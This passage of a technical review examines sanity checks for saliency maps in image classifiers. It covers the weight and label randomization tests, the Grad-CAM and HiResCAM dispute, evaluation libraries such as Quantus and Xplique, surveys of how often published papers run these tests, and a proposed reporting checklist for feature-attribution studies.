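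*Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) studied networks that infer a person's mental state from brain data, and found Guided Backpropagation and the gradient among the best methods on both the weight and the label test. The researchers then hid the parts of the input that each method ranked highest. The networks' accuracy fell faster with Integrated Gradients' rankings than with those of the gradient or Guided Backpropagation. So the methods whose maps changed most with the network were not the best at finding the parts of the input its accuracy depended on.

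Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps located the disease and whether they stayed similar when the team retrained the network. All eight methods failed at least one criterion. On pneumothorax, the best method scored 0.224 for localization (the area under the precision-recall curve), compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the disease. The researchers recommended such a network for locating abnormalities. This is sensible, but an outline doesn't explain how a separate classifier reached its diagnosis.

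### Grad-CAM and what passing doesn't show

Grad-CAM benefited from the 2018 results, which some researchers have cited as a recommendation. *Exploring interpretability in deep learning prediction of successful ablation therapy*, a study of treatment for an irregular heartbeat, states that the tests demonstrated that Grad-CAM could support tasks requiring explanations faithful to the model and the data. Other researchers have run the weight test on their own Grad-CAM maps, as in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*. But a Grad-CAM map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which parts of the input the network used.

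Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced one such error to Grad-CAM's use of a single, averaged gradient for each whole feature map. The network itself may treat the same pattern as evidence for a class in one part of the picture and as evidence against it in another. Here is a made-up feature map with four cells, in a network whose last layer simply multiplies each cell by a weight and adds up the results:

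| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight (gradient) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | −4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights average 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged. Its brightest cell is the one that lowered the score. HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin proposed, leaves out the averaging and multiplies cell by cell:

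$$E_{\text{HiRes}}(x) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the example, this gives exactly the third row. The weight randomization test can't detect the error, because a real network has hundreds of feature maps and new weights change how much each one contributes to the Grad-CAM map. The map therefore changes, and the method passes.

Draelos and Carin proved that, for a network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, HiResCAM shows exactly which cells raised the score. They then measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the correct ones on a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The average distance varied by object and network, from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as the proof guarantees.

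Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the object's true outline, at 29.4 against 28.9 per cent for one network and 31.8 against 29.1 per cent for the other. By the standards used before 2018, Grad-CAM would have been judged the better method, although it was the less faithful one. They argued that overlap should never be used to judge an explanation.

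For two lung abnormalities in CT scans, Grad-CAM gave the false impression that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was using the correct region.

The criticism doesn't apply to networks that average each feature map before a single final layer, because every cell in a map then has the same weight and the two methods agree exactly. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues' main network, ends in the same way, so even a much stricter test of Grad-CAM's last-layer maps on it would not have revealed the problem. For networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG, neither method has a guarantee. The guarantee also covers only cells of the last feature maps, each of which can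 depend on a wide area of the photograph.

Molnar gives an example of what this means for a user. He used VGG-16 to classify a photograph of a dog beside a copy of his book, and it predicted "greyhound". Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. The network may have relied on the book, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area. Grad-CAM's results on the sanity checks don't help the user tell which.

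According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*, Selvaraju and colleagues chose Grad-CAM's averaging step because it gave the best results. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) acknowledges that Grad-CAM passes the sanity checks but agrees with Draelos and Carin that using one coefficient for a whole feature map can wrongly highlight some regions. Some researchers have adopted the alternative, HiResCAM. *Through the Static* (2025), for example, applies it to malware files converted into images.

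Other studies still choose saliency maps by appearance. *Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health* took its Grad-CAM maps from a middle layer because early layers gave meaningless maps and late ones gave maps that were too coarse. Where Grad-CAM "failed to yield an interpretable map", it tried a neighbouring layer or a related method, Layer-CAM. The paper discloses each exception, but a map chosen because people can interpret it is weak evidence that the network's reasoning is sound.

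### Integrated Gradients without a settled verdict

In the 2018 exchange, Integrated Gradients scored well when the signs of its attributions were kept, but poorly when they were dropped. Sundararajan and Taly wanted people to see the signs, so they drew positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. In these images, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign for a trained network. For a randomized network, the strokes broke up, and parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative.

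Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out that the usual pictures hide the size of the scores. As they randomized the network, its score for the original label collapsed and, by completeness, the total of the pixel scores went towards zero. But the drawing software stretches each map to fill the full range of brightness, so a map with tiny scores looks as bold as one with large scores. They admitted that their own pictures had this problem. The total is only a limited defence of the method, because a user can get the same number by running the network on the image and the baseline, without drawing a map. The map adds the division of that total among the pixels, and the signs of the scores are better evidence about this division than the total is.

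Later writers report the results differently. Molnar lists Integrated Gradients among the methods tested but doesn't say whether it passed. According to Sixt and colleagues, the 2018 paper reported that only Guided Backpropagation failed. Draelos and Carin counted gradient times input, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, among the failures. They argued that HiResCAM, which applies the same multiplication to feature maps, should avoid the problem because it never multiplies by the raw image, but they didn't report running the test on it.

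New experiments haven't settled how reliable Integrated Gradients is. Sixt and colleagues excluded it from the failure they had discovered, because it averages true gradients. But they also cited a benchmark called ROAR, which removes the pixels that a method ranks highest and retrains the network without them. On that benchmark, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly, and worse than a random ranking. In Arun and colleagues' study, Integrated Gradients failed the weight test for both diseases, though the test used SSIM, a measure on which it had already done badly in 2018. More worryingly, its maps located pneumonia no better for the trained network than for a random one, although they did locate pneumothorax better.

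The remaining arguments for Integrated Gradients are mostly mathematical. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe completeness as a theorem about the method that holds for any dataset or network. They call the sanity checks necessary but not sufficient, and they stress that the scores are meaningful only relative to the chosen baseline. If a user accepts the baseline, the method divides the output exactly, but it does not guarantee that a person will read the resulting picture correctly.

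### Whether people stopped using them

No one has documented whether the 2018 paper reduced the use of Guided Backpropagation. Studies like the one on lung screening show that the paper changed particular decisions, but not how common such decisions were. Measuring the effect would require counting the methods used each year before and after 2018, and separating the paper's influence from that of other changes.

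Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms and Nie and colleagues' proof had already given people reasons to avoid Guided Backpropagation, but there were also reasons to keep using it. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated the method highly, and Molnar, who reports its failure, also directs readers to iNNvestigate, a software library that includes it.

It is similarly hard to tell how much the sanity checks contributed to Grad-CAM's popularity. The COVID paper calls it "arguably" the most used and cited saliency technique, but this is an impression rather than a count. Draelos and Carin attribute its appeal to its speed, its clean maps, how its maps differ between classes and its compatibility with any convolutional network. Grad-CAM had all of these advantages before the sanity checks. Researchers who cite the 2018 paper in support of Grad-CAM may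 have chosen the method because of the paper, or they may have cited it to justify a choice they had already made.

Many researchers also moved from convolutional networks to transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Guided Backpropagation is a rule for ReLUs, which many transformers don't use, and Grad-CAM was designed for the feature maps of convolutional layers. The use of both methods could therefore have declined without any influence from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Integrated Gradients needs only a gradient and a baseline, so it is easier to apply to transformers, and its continued use there wouldn't show that researchers had judged it sound.

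## Quantus and other toolkits

Anyone who wanted to repeat the weight test after 2018 had to decide which layers to randomize and how to compare the maps. Arun and colleagues also had to devise their own threshold for passing. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) complained in *Quantus* that researchers kept devising their own experiments, with different settings and preprocessing, and that the results were hard to compare and sometimes contradictory. They built a free Python library, also called Quantus, that offers many existing tests of explanations as ready-made functions. A user supplies a trained network, some images with their labels and the saliency maps, and gets the scores with a single line of code.

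### The tests as functions

Quantus sorts its measures into six groups. The last column gives the number of measures in each group as of January 2023, when the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the Quantus paper.

| Group | What it tests | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the features with the highest scores affect the model's output most | 9 |
| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the input changes slightly | 4 |
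| Localization | Whether the highlights fall on a marked region, such as an annotator's box | 6 |
| Complexity | Whether the map highlights only a few features | 3 |
| Randomization | Whether the map deteriorates as the model or the labels become random | 2 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the method has certain mathematical properties, such as completeness | 3 |

Quantus includes most of the standards from before 2018, such as pixel flipping and the pointing game. Hedström and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues for the randomization group, so the 2018 paper's influence on that group is documented. Other researchers have used the six groups. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, includes them in its own classification.

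The weight randomization function compares the trained network's map $e$ of an image with $\hat{e}_l$, the map for the same image and class once the randomization has reached layer $l$. The score for that step is

$$\hat{q}_l = \rho(e, \hat{e}_l)$$

where $\rho$ is a similarity measure. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which used Quantus to test a new explanation method, lists three possible orders. "Top-down" is cascading randomization, from the output towards the input. "Bottom-up" starts at the input instead, and "independent" randomizes one layer at a time. The similarity measure in that study was Spearman's rank correlation, so each score was between 1 and −1. The researchers also modified the Quantus code to save the intermediate maps, which showed that the structure disappeared as soon as one layer was random, from whichever end they started.

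Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists Random Logit as the other function in the group. (A logit is the raw score that a network gives to a class.) Xplique's *Random Logit Metric*, part of the documentation of another open-source toolkit, describes a measure of the same name. That measure computes one map for the correct class and one for another class picked at random, compares the two using SSIM, and averages the results over all the images. This automates the comparison that Selvaraju and colleagues made with their photograph of a cat and a dog. The network keeps all its trained weights, so the measure tests whether a map depends on the class, not whether it depends on what the network learned.

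Neither function runs the label randomization test, because that test needs a second network trained on shuffled labels and each function receives only one trained network. The weight randomization test, unlike most measures, needs the saliency method itself, because it has to generate new maps. Pixel flipping, for example, can score maps the user has already generated. Xplique's *API* divides its measures into two classes according to whether they need the saliency method.

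### What a single score leaves out

Adebayo and colleagues plotted similarity against the number of randomized layers, using several similarity measures, and printed the maps alongside. A reader could see at which layer a map changed. Someone who wants to compare ten methods on three networks will probably prefer one number for each, such as the average over all the steps. Here are made-up correlations for two methods:

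| | Last layer random | Half the layers random | Most layers random | All layers random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Method B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Methods A and B have the same average similarity, but method A's map changes as soon as the last layer is randomized. The similarity that remains may come entirely from the shared input, as Sundararajan and Taly found when they left out the black pixels of their digits. Method B's map doesn't depend on the last layer, so it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

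Ranking methods by their scores also gives the test a meaning it didn't have in 2018. The invariance argument implies that a map which ignores the weights is useless for debugging them. It doesn't imply that a method with a correlation of 0.1 is better than one with 0.2. Yet Xplique scores its *Model Randomization Metric* from −1 to 1, with the instruction that "lower scores are better". Taken literally, this makes −1 the ideal. Two unrelated maps have a correlation of about 0, whereas a correlation of −1 means that the random network's map orders the pixels exactly backwards, so reversing it recovers the original order.

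Default settings matter too, since many users never change them. By default, Xplique randomizes only the quarter of the layers nearest the output. A method that responds only to the early layers would do badly on this test but might pass if all the layers were randomized. Hedström and colleagues knew that such choices can determine the outcome of an evaluation, and they built warnings and guidelines into Quantus to make users think about them.

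### Why a faithful map might hardly change

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the weight test and the deletion test rank saliency methods very differently. Its version of the deletion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell, using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but did worse than them on the weight test.

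Most of these researchers had helped invent Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, so they had a stake in the answer. But their explanation rests on mathematics that others can check. Part of it concerns the similarity measure. For a small window of two maps, $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

$$\frac{2ab + c}{a^2 + b^2 + c}\cdot\frac{2k + d}{v + w + d}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two maps' average scores in the window, $v$ and $w$ are their variances, $k$ is the covariance between the maps, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. If one of the maps is random noise, the covariance is about zero. The second fraction is then small whenever the scores vary much within the window, and so is the whole product. A method that drew pure noise would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so their good results may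 be partly due to the noise rather than to any sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can't separate the two.

Their other argument concerns the network. Cascading randomization begins at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their trained weights. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the part that is still trained and $g$ is the random part above it. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a certain pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map should leave the pixel dark both before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues illustrated this with a VGG-16 network by keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest, with five different sets of random weights. In the Layer-wise Relevance Propagation maps, the surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant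 throughout, while features such as the outline of a fish stayed visible.

Strong activations in the trained layers also tend to dominate the output of the random layers that follow. Suppose two units in the last trained layer have activations of 5 and 1, and the next layer multiplies each by a fresh random weight from a normal distribution centred on zero. Binder and colleagues proved a formula which implies that, when the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker unit's contribution will equal or exceed it only about 6 per cent of the time. A faithful map will therefore probably continue to highlight the parts of the picture that activated the trained layers strongly.

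Randomizing a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it to that layer's result. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the explanation remained largely the same. A completely different explanation would have been wrong, because the network still behaved much as it had before.

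These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly when the upper layers are randomized. They don't justify a map that stays the same, as the Guided Backpropagation map did when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16. That network has no skip connections, and new weights in its last layer change every class score. The deletion results don't settle the matter either. Binder and colleagues admitted that deleting parts of an image produces implausible pictures and that the result depends on how the experimenter replaces the missing parts, so either test could be wrong when the two disagree.

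Binder and colleagues agreed that an explanation should respond to a change in the weights, but they objected to using the similarity score for ranking. They recommended it only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect on the map. In the preprint's abstract they called the test "often overestimated", while in the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023 they wrote more mildly that people can overinterpret it. They also suggested scoring only the pixels to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. But they acknowledged that such repairs would be hard to define in general or would have to suit a particular architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

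*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test roughly as recommended. Its new saliency method produces maps that can look like edge drawings, so the researchers compared the maps for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after randomizing every weight. The average correlation was 0.278, and the highlighted areas overlapped in only about 4 per cent of their combined area. They took this as evidence that the method isn't a fixed edge detector, which is as much as the test can support.

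### The smooth and efficient versions

Two of the critics, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, then joined Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne in trying to repair the test. They presented two new versions in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) gave a longer account in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The smooth version reduces noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise to $N$ copies of the image, averages their maps for the trained network and for the randomized one, and compares the averages:

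$$\hat{q} = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{e}_{l,i}\Big)$$

This applies the idea behind SmoothGrad to the test instead of the explanation. Hedström and colleagues recommended 50 copies, so the test takes about 50 times as much computation. As they expected, smoothing worsened the scores of the gradient methods and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation.

However, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the methods. Hedström and colleagues also questioned their own procedure, because noise is arguably a property of a saliency method, and someone who uses the method will see the noisy map, not the smoothed one.

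The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into $B$ bins and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the scores in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

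For example, suppose 85 per cent of the trained network's scores are in one bin and the rest are spread equally over three others. The entropy is 0.59. If the random network's scores fill all four bins equally, the entropy is 1.39, so the result is a rise of about 136 per cent. Hedström and colleagues reasoned that a fully random network is less certain about its output, so a faithful map of it should contain less information and more disorder. The test needs only two maps for each image, and layer order doesn't matter because all the layers are randomized at once.

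The efficient test reversed one of the best-known results of 2018 by ranking Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues ran it on ten methods, using two ImageNet networks and small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best. They also included maps made of random numbers, which should come last. The random maps did worse than under the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

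The efficient test can miss changes in a map because it uses a histogram, which records how often each score occurs but not where in the picture. If randomizing the network only moved the same scores to different pixels, the map could look completely different and the test would still return zero. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a map does not depend on the weights, which is the one thing the original test was good at detecting.

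Hedström and colleagues reported that every method they tested changed to some extent and therefore passes the yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights. This fits the corrected Guided Backpropagation results, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Binder and colleagues thought that randomizing from the bottom up might work better because it removes the strongly activated features first, and Hedström and colleagues also preferred that order. But by the time the randomization reaches the last layer, the map may already have changed so much that nobody can tell whether it depended on that layer.

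They also recommended changing the preprocessing. The original code rescaled each map using its smallest and largest scores, so a single extreme pixel could change the scale of the whole map. Binder and colleagues had instead divided the scores by a measure of their typical size, which preserves their signs and makes methods easier to compare.

Both new versions are available in Quantus. According to Quantus' *Releases*, later updates fixed errors in the efficient version and extended the smooth one, and version 0.5.1 restored a warning that the library prints for the original 2018 test. The library therefore reflects the criticism, but users can still run the original test and rank methods by its score.

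### Testing the tests

Hedström and colleagues had to show that the new versions were better than the old one, which was difficult without known correct answers to check against. They used MetaQuantus, a framework for evaluating evaluation measures that *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the year before. Measures of the same property often disagree, which prompted the framework. One example in the paper compared three saliency methods on a network that classified digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The gradient ranked first or last depending on which measure of faithfulness was used.

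MetaQuantus applies minor and disruptive disturbances to the images or the network's weights. A minor disturbance is too small to change the network's prediction, so a reliable measure should give nearly the same scores and rank the methods in the same order. A disruptive disturbance is large, and a reliable measure should react to it. MetaQuantus checks both the scores and the rankings for each kind of disturbance, then averages the four results into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

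Hedström and colleagues tried the original weight test and its two successors on 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of saliency methods. The original test scored 0.61 on average, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The efficient version scored highest in nine combinations and the smooth version in the other seven. But the original test beat the efficient version in four combinations and the smooth version in four others, and not all of the differences were statistically significant. The improvement is modest, and no version came close to 1. Three of the four researchers had also helped create MetaQuantus, so a replication by another group would be useful.

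MetaQuantus measures whether a test behaves consistently (reliability), but it can't establish whether the test measures what its users think it does (validity). Hedström and colleagues stated this limit explicitly. It arises because there are no ground-truth explanations to compare against. A test could rank methods very consistently by the amount of noise in their maps without measuring faithfulness.

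### Which toolkits include randomization

When Hedström and colleagues compared Quantus with three other libraries for the 2023 paper, none of the others had a randomization measure. Captum, a widely used library for explaining PyTorch models, had one measure of faithfulness and one of robustness. AIX360 had two measures of faithfulness, and TorchRay had one of localization. Several libraries that draw saliency maps, including iNNvestigate, had no evaluation measures.

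Xplique, a toolbox for TensorFlow models, added randomization tests later. The documentation for version 1.0.1, released in mid-2023, doesn't list them. The current documentation lists both the weight test and Random Logit and credits them to Adebayo and colleagues, quoting their abstract. This credit shows that their paper influenced code from outside the Quantus team, but it overstates their contribution to Random Logit, since two teams had compared maps across classes before 2018.

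Benchmarks, which run many methods through a fixed set of tests, are less consistent about including randomization tests. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which introduced a large benchmark called LATEC, cites Quantus but evaluates methods on faithfulness, robustness and complexity, without a randomization group. OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, has no such group either. But a catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, a German research institute for artificial intelligence, includes the weight test with its different layer orders and similarity measures. The works it cites for comparing maps in this way include a study by Bommer and colleagues, who wrote a guide to choosing explanation methods in climate science. Bommer, Hedström and Höhne worked on both that guide and MetaQuantus, so the guide is hardly independent evidence that the test has spread.

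The Quantus library has grown to more than 35 measures, according to its own description, and researchers continue to add to it. For example, Quantus implements the method for judging explanations proposed in *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025). A researcher can now run the weight test in PyTorch or TensorFlow without writing it from scratch, but a user of Captum's own measures or of LATEC could complete an evaluation without randomizing any weights.

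## Method papers, peer review and reporting checklists

Quantus made the weight test easy to run, but that doesn't mean anyone expected it. If reviewers had expected it after 2018, papers introducing explanation methods for neural networks should routinely report the result. Nauta and colleagues recorded how such papers evaluated their methods. They searched twelve large conferences, including NeurIPS, for papers from 2014 to 2020 with a form of "explain" or "interpret" in the title. Of the 606 papers they found, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 of those introduced a new one. All of these papers had passed peer review, so their evaluations also show what reviewers were willing to accept.

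### What accepted papers reported

A third of the 312 method papers relied on examples alone. 58 per cent used some quantitative measure, 22 per cent included a user study, and some did both. Only 23 per cent of the user studies, or about 5 per cent of all the method papers, involved experts in the field the explanations were meant for.

The share of papers with only examples fell over the period, and the share with quantitative measures rose slightly. User studies stayed at around 20 per cent. Nauta and colleagues left 2014 and 2015 out of the trend because they had only eight papers from those two years. They also compared their results with older surveys. In one, only 5 per cent of the papers had evaluated their method and quantified the result. In another, of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, 21 per cent contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. The improvement is probably real, but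 Nauta and colleagues acknowledged that differences in the venues surveyed may explain part of it.

Papers that only applied or evaluated existing methods became much more common in 2019 and again in 2020. The sanity checks may have caused this by encouraging researchers to test each other's methods, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did, because the whole field was growing and researchers had complained about evaluation by example before 2018.

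Quantitative measures also don't always measure faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues sorted the measures by twelve properties of a good explanation. Researchers most often measured coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already know or believe, and output-completeness, which is how fully it accounts for the model's output. They measured correctness, Nauta and colleagues' term for faithfulness, less often. Seventy-three of the method papers measured exactly one property, often coherence. A paper that reports only how well its maps overlap with an annotator's boxes, for example, uses a quantitative measure of plausibility.

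Nauta and colleagues also listed the papers that used each kind of measure. Counting some of these lists gives the following totals, out of all 361 papers:

| What the researchers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with an expected one, such as an annotator's box | 62 |
| Deleted or added features step by step, in order of importance | 31 |
| Used artificial data for which they knew what the model should rely on | 18 |
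| Deleted one feature at a time | 10 |
| Compared the explanations for different classes | 6 |
| Randomized the model's weights | 5 |
| Shuffled the training labels | 3 |

The three papers that used the label test also used the weight test, so only five papers, or 1.4 per cent, used either. One of the five was a later study by Adebayo and three colleagues, and another was the paper in which Sixt and colleagues examined why methods fail. That leaves at most three papers whose researchers ran the weight test as a routine check on their own method. One of these dealt with sequential data, so the test had begun to spread beyond photographs.

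The true rate was certainly higher than 1.4 per cent among the papers for which the test made sense. Adebayo and colleagues presented the test in December 2018, so few papers before 2019 could have used it. It suits importance scores and heatmaps better than explanations written as text. Nauta and colleagues didn't read appendices, where an additional check might naturally appear. Their title search also missed many papers about "saliency" or "attribution", including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* itself.

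Most of these limits apply equally to the step-by-step deletion test, which six times as many papers used. That test came out about three years earlier, which may explain some of the difference. But if reviewers at these conferences had insisted on the weight test in 2019 and 2020, far more than five papers would have included it.

What reviewers accepted also varied by conference. At the more application-oriented ones, roughly half of the method papers gave only examples, compared with 20 to 30 per cent at the more theoretical ones. These counts show that authors could publish without the weight test, but they are limited evidence of what reviewers asked for. A reviewer may have requested the test for a paper that the conference then rejected, or the authors may have added the result to an appendix.

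Some authors left out quantitative evaluation, arguing that their model was interpretable by design, so the explanation was part of the model and couldn't misrepresent it. Nauta and colleagues cite the objections that even a transparent model can become too large for a person to follow and that built-in explanations should meet the same standards as any others. They also describe a test for such models that reverses the 2018 one. The experimenter randomizes the explanation inside the model and checks whether the output changes, rather than randomizing the model and checking whether the explanation changes. If the output stays the same, the model wasn't using its supposed explanation. Only two of the 361 papers included this test.

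### After 2020

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a later review, allows a more direct check because nearly all the work it covers appeared more than a year after the 2018 paper. It covers peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024, mostly of models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. The models use attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. Sorted by the Quantus groups, 18 studies fall under faithfulness, five under localization, two under complexity, one under robustness and none under randomization.

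There are 47 entries for qualitative judgements by people, based on intuition, domain knowledge or comparisons. They come from 37 studies, because some studies appear under more than one of these headings. Thirty-seven is still more than the number listed under all the objective measures combined.

Most of these researchers explained their models with attention weights rather than the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, which may be why the test didn't occur to them. But a researcher can also randomize a transformer's weights and redraw its attention map. The sample is small and covers only one branch of the field. Within that branch, the sanity checks seem to have had little effect on how researchers evaluated explanations.

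Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted the measures in them into 41 groups. The total is close to Nauta and colleagues' 361, but Dembinsky and colleagues looked for publications about evaluation measures rather than papers that present explanation methods, so their total doesn't indicate how often anyone runs a particular test.

Authors have many measures to choose from. Nauta and colleagues identified 29 kinds, and a later count reached 41. Some of the increase may come from sorting the measures differently, but many of them are recent. If a reviewer asks only for "quantitative evaluation", an author can comply without randomizing anything, and can pick a measure on which the new method does well.

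Dembinsky and colleagues also compared 30 earlier reviews of explainable AI and listed the properties that each used to classify measures. Only two of the reviews, the Quantus paper and the guide for climate science, include randomization as a property, and their teams overlap. Nauta and colleagues instead put the weight test under correctness and the label test under contrastivity, meaning whether an explanation distinguishes one outcome from another. Dembinsky and colleagues' own seven properties are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The DFKI catalogue, the interactive version of their framework, includes the weight test, but a researcher who chose one measure for each property could leave it out.

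They still describe evaluation as inconsistent and rarely systematic, with many studies relying on a few examples. They cite Nauta and colleagues, among others, for this, so their evidence partly overlaps with that paper's.

### Citing the test and running it

Individual papers have continued to run the weight test, including the 2025 paper on Distance Explainer and the 2026 paper *What Pixels Are Enough?*. But many more researchers may know the 2018 paper than have ever run the test, and the paper's citation count would not show how many have run it.

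People cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for several purposes. The researchers who studied lung screening and irregular heartbeats cited it to justify their choice of saliency method, so they relied on results from other networks and images. Nauta and colleagues cite it as a warning against judging maps by eye. Dembinsky and colleagues cite it, along with two other works, for the claim that people struggle to judge the value of explanations. In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, but they tested saliency methods rather than people.

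Researchers can also simplify results when they cite them. Sarpong and Commey's table of which methods pass the two tests lists Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing both. It cites the 2018 paper, which reported mixed results for both methods. Sarpong and Commey warn that a method's result depends on the implementation, architecture and dataset, but a hurried reader could still use the table to justify Integrated Gradients and cite the 2018 paper for a clear pass.

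To count how many researchers run the test, someone would therefore have to check the citing papers for comparisons of explanations before and after randomization. Even that would miss authors who ran the test through a toolkit and cited only the toolkit.

### A checklist for attribution studies

Nauta and colleagues wanted explanation methods to meet minimum standards, as predictive models do. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a list of what authors should report when they use feature attribution. They compared their survey with ten earlier ones and found that none of those offered such a checklist. It has ten items:

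| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, the input and the exact output being explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores were processed for display |
| R3 | The baseline |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent, or how inputs were altered |
| R5 | The path or sampling strategy |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't |
| R7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds |
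| R8 | The result of the weight test or the label test |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply |

Several of these items would have helped in the earlier disputes. Under R2, authors must say whether they dropped the signs of the scores or rescaled them, which was the main issue Adebayo and colleagues disputed with the inventors of Integrated Gradients. Under R3, readers would learn when a map used a black baseline and so could never highlight a black pixel.

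Sarpong and Commey include the sanity checks in the minimum under R8. They write that if a method is largely insensitive to a model's weights, its maps shouldn't on their own support strong claims about how that model reasons. They consider the tests necessary but not sufficient, and they ask for further evidence in R9.

Authors need to report only one of the two tests. Most who work with large networks will probably choose the weight test, because the label test requires training a second model. That choice is reasonable, but the weight test doesn't establish whether a map shows how inputs relate to the correct labels.

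Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with two examples, and both show that R8 needs more detail. In the first, a lender explains a credit-risk model made of many decision trees. According to the R8 entry, the method passes the weight test because the cosine similarity to the attribution "under random weights" is below 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.) But decision trees have values at the ends of their branches and rules for splitting the data, not layers of weights like a neural network, and the entry doesn't specify whether the lender randomized the values, the rules or both. The label test would fit better. As Nauta and colleagues point out, it works for any type of model, and retraining decision trees on shuffled labels usually takes little compute.

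The second example applies Integrated Gradients to ResNet-50, an image classifier. The R8 entry reports only a pass under cascading randomization. A reviewer couldn't tell how the authors compared the maps, whether they kept the signs, how many images they used or what they counted as a pass. Keeping or dropping the signs can decide whether Integrated Gradients passes, and a ResNet's skip connections can also affect the result. The examples are meant to show how brief a report can be, but this one is too brief for a reviewer to judge the result.

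A useful R8 entry would state what the authors randomized and in what order, how they measured similarity, and how similar two unrelated maps would be on the same measure. It should also cover several random draws, which Nauta and colleagues recommend in case two explanations look alike by chance.

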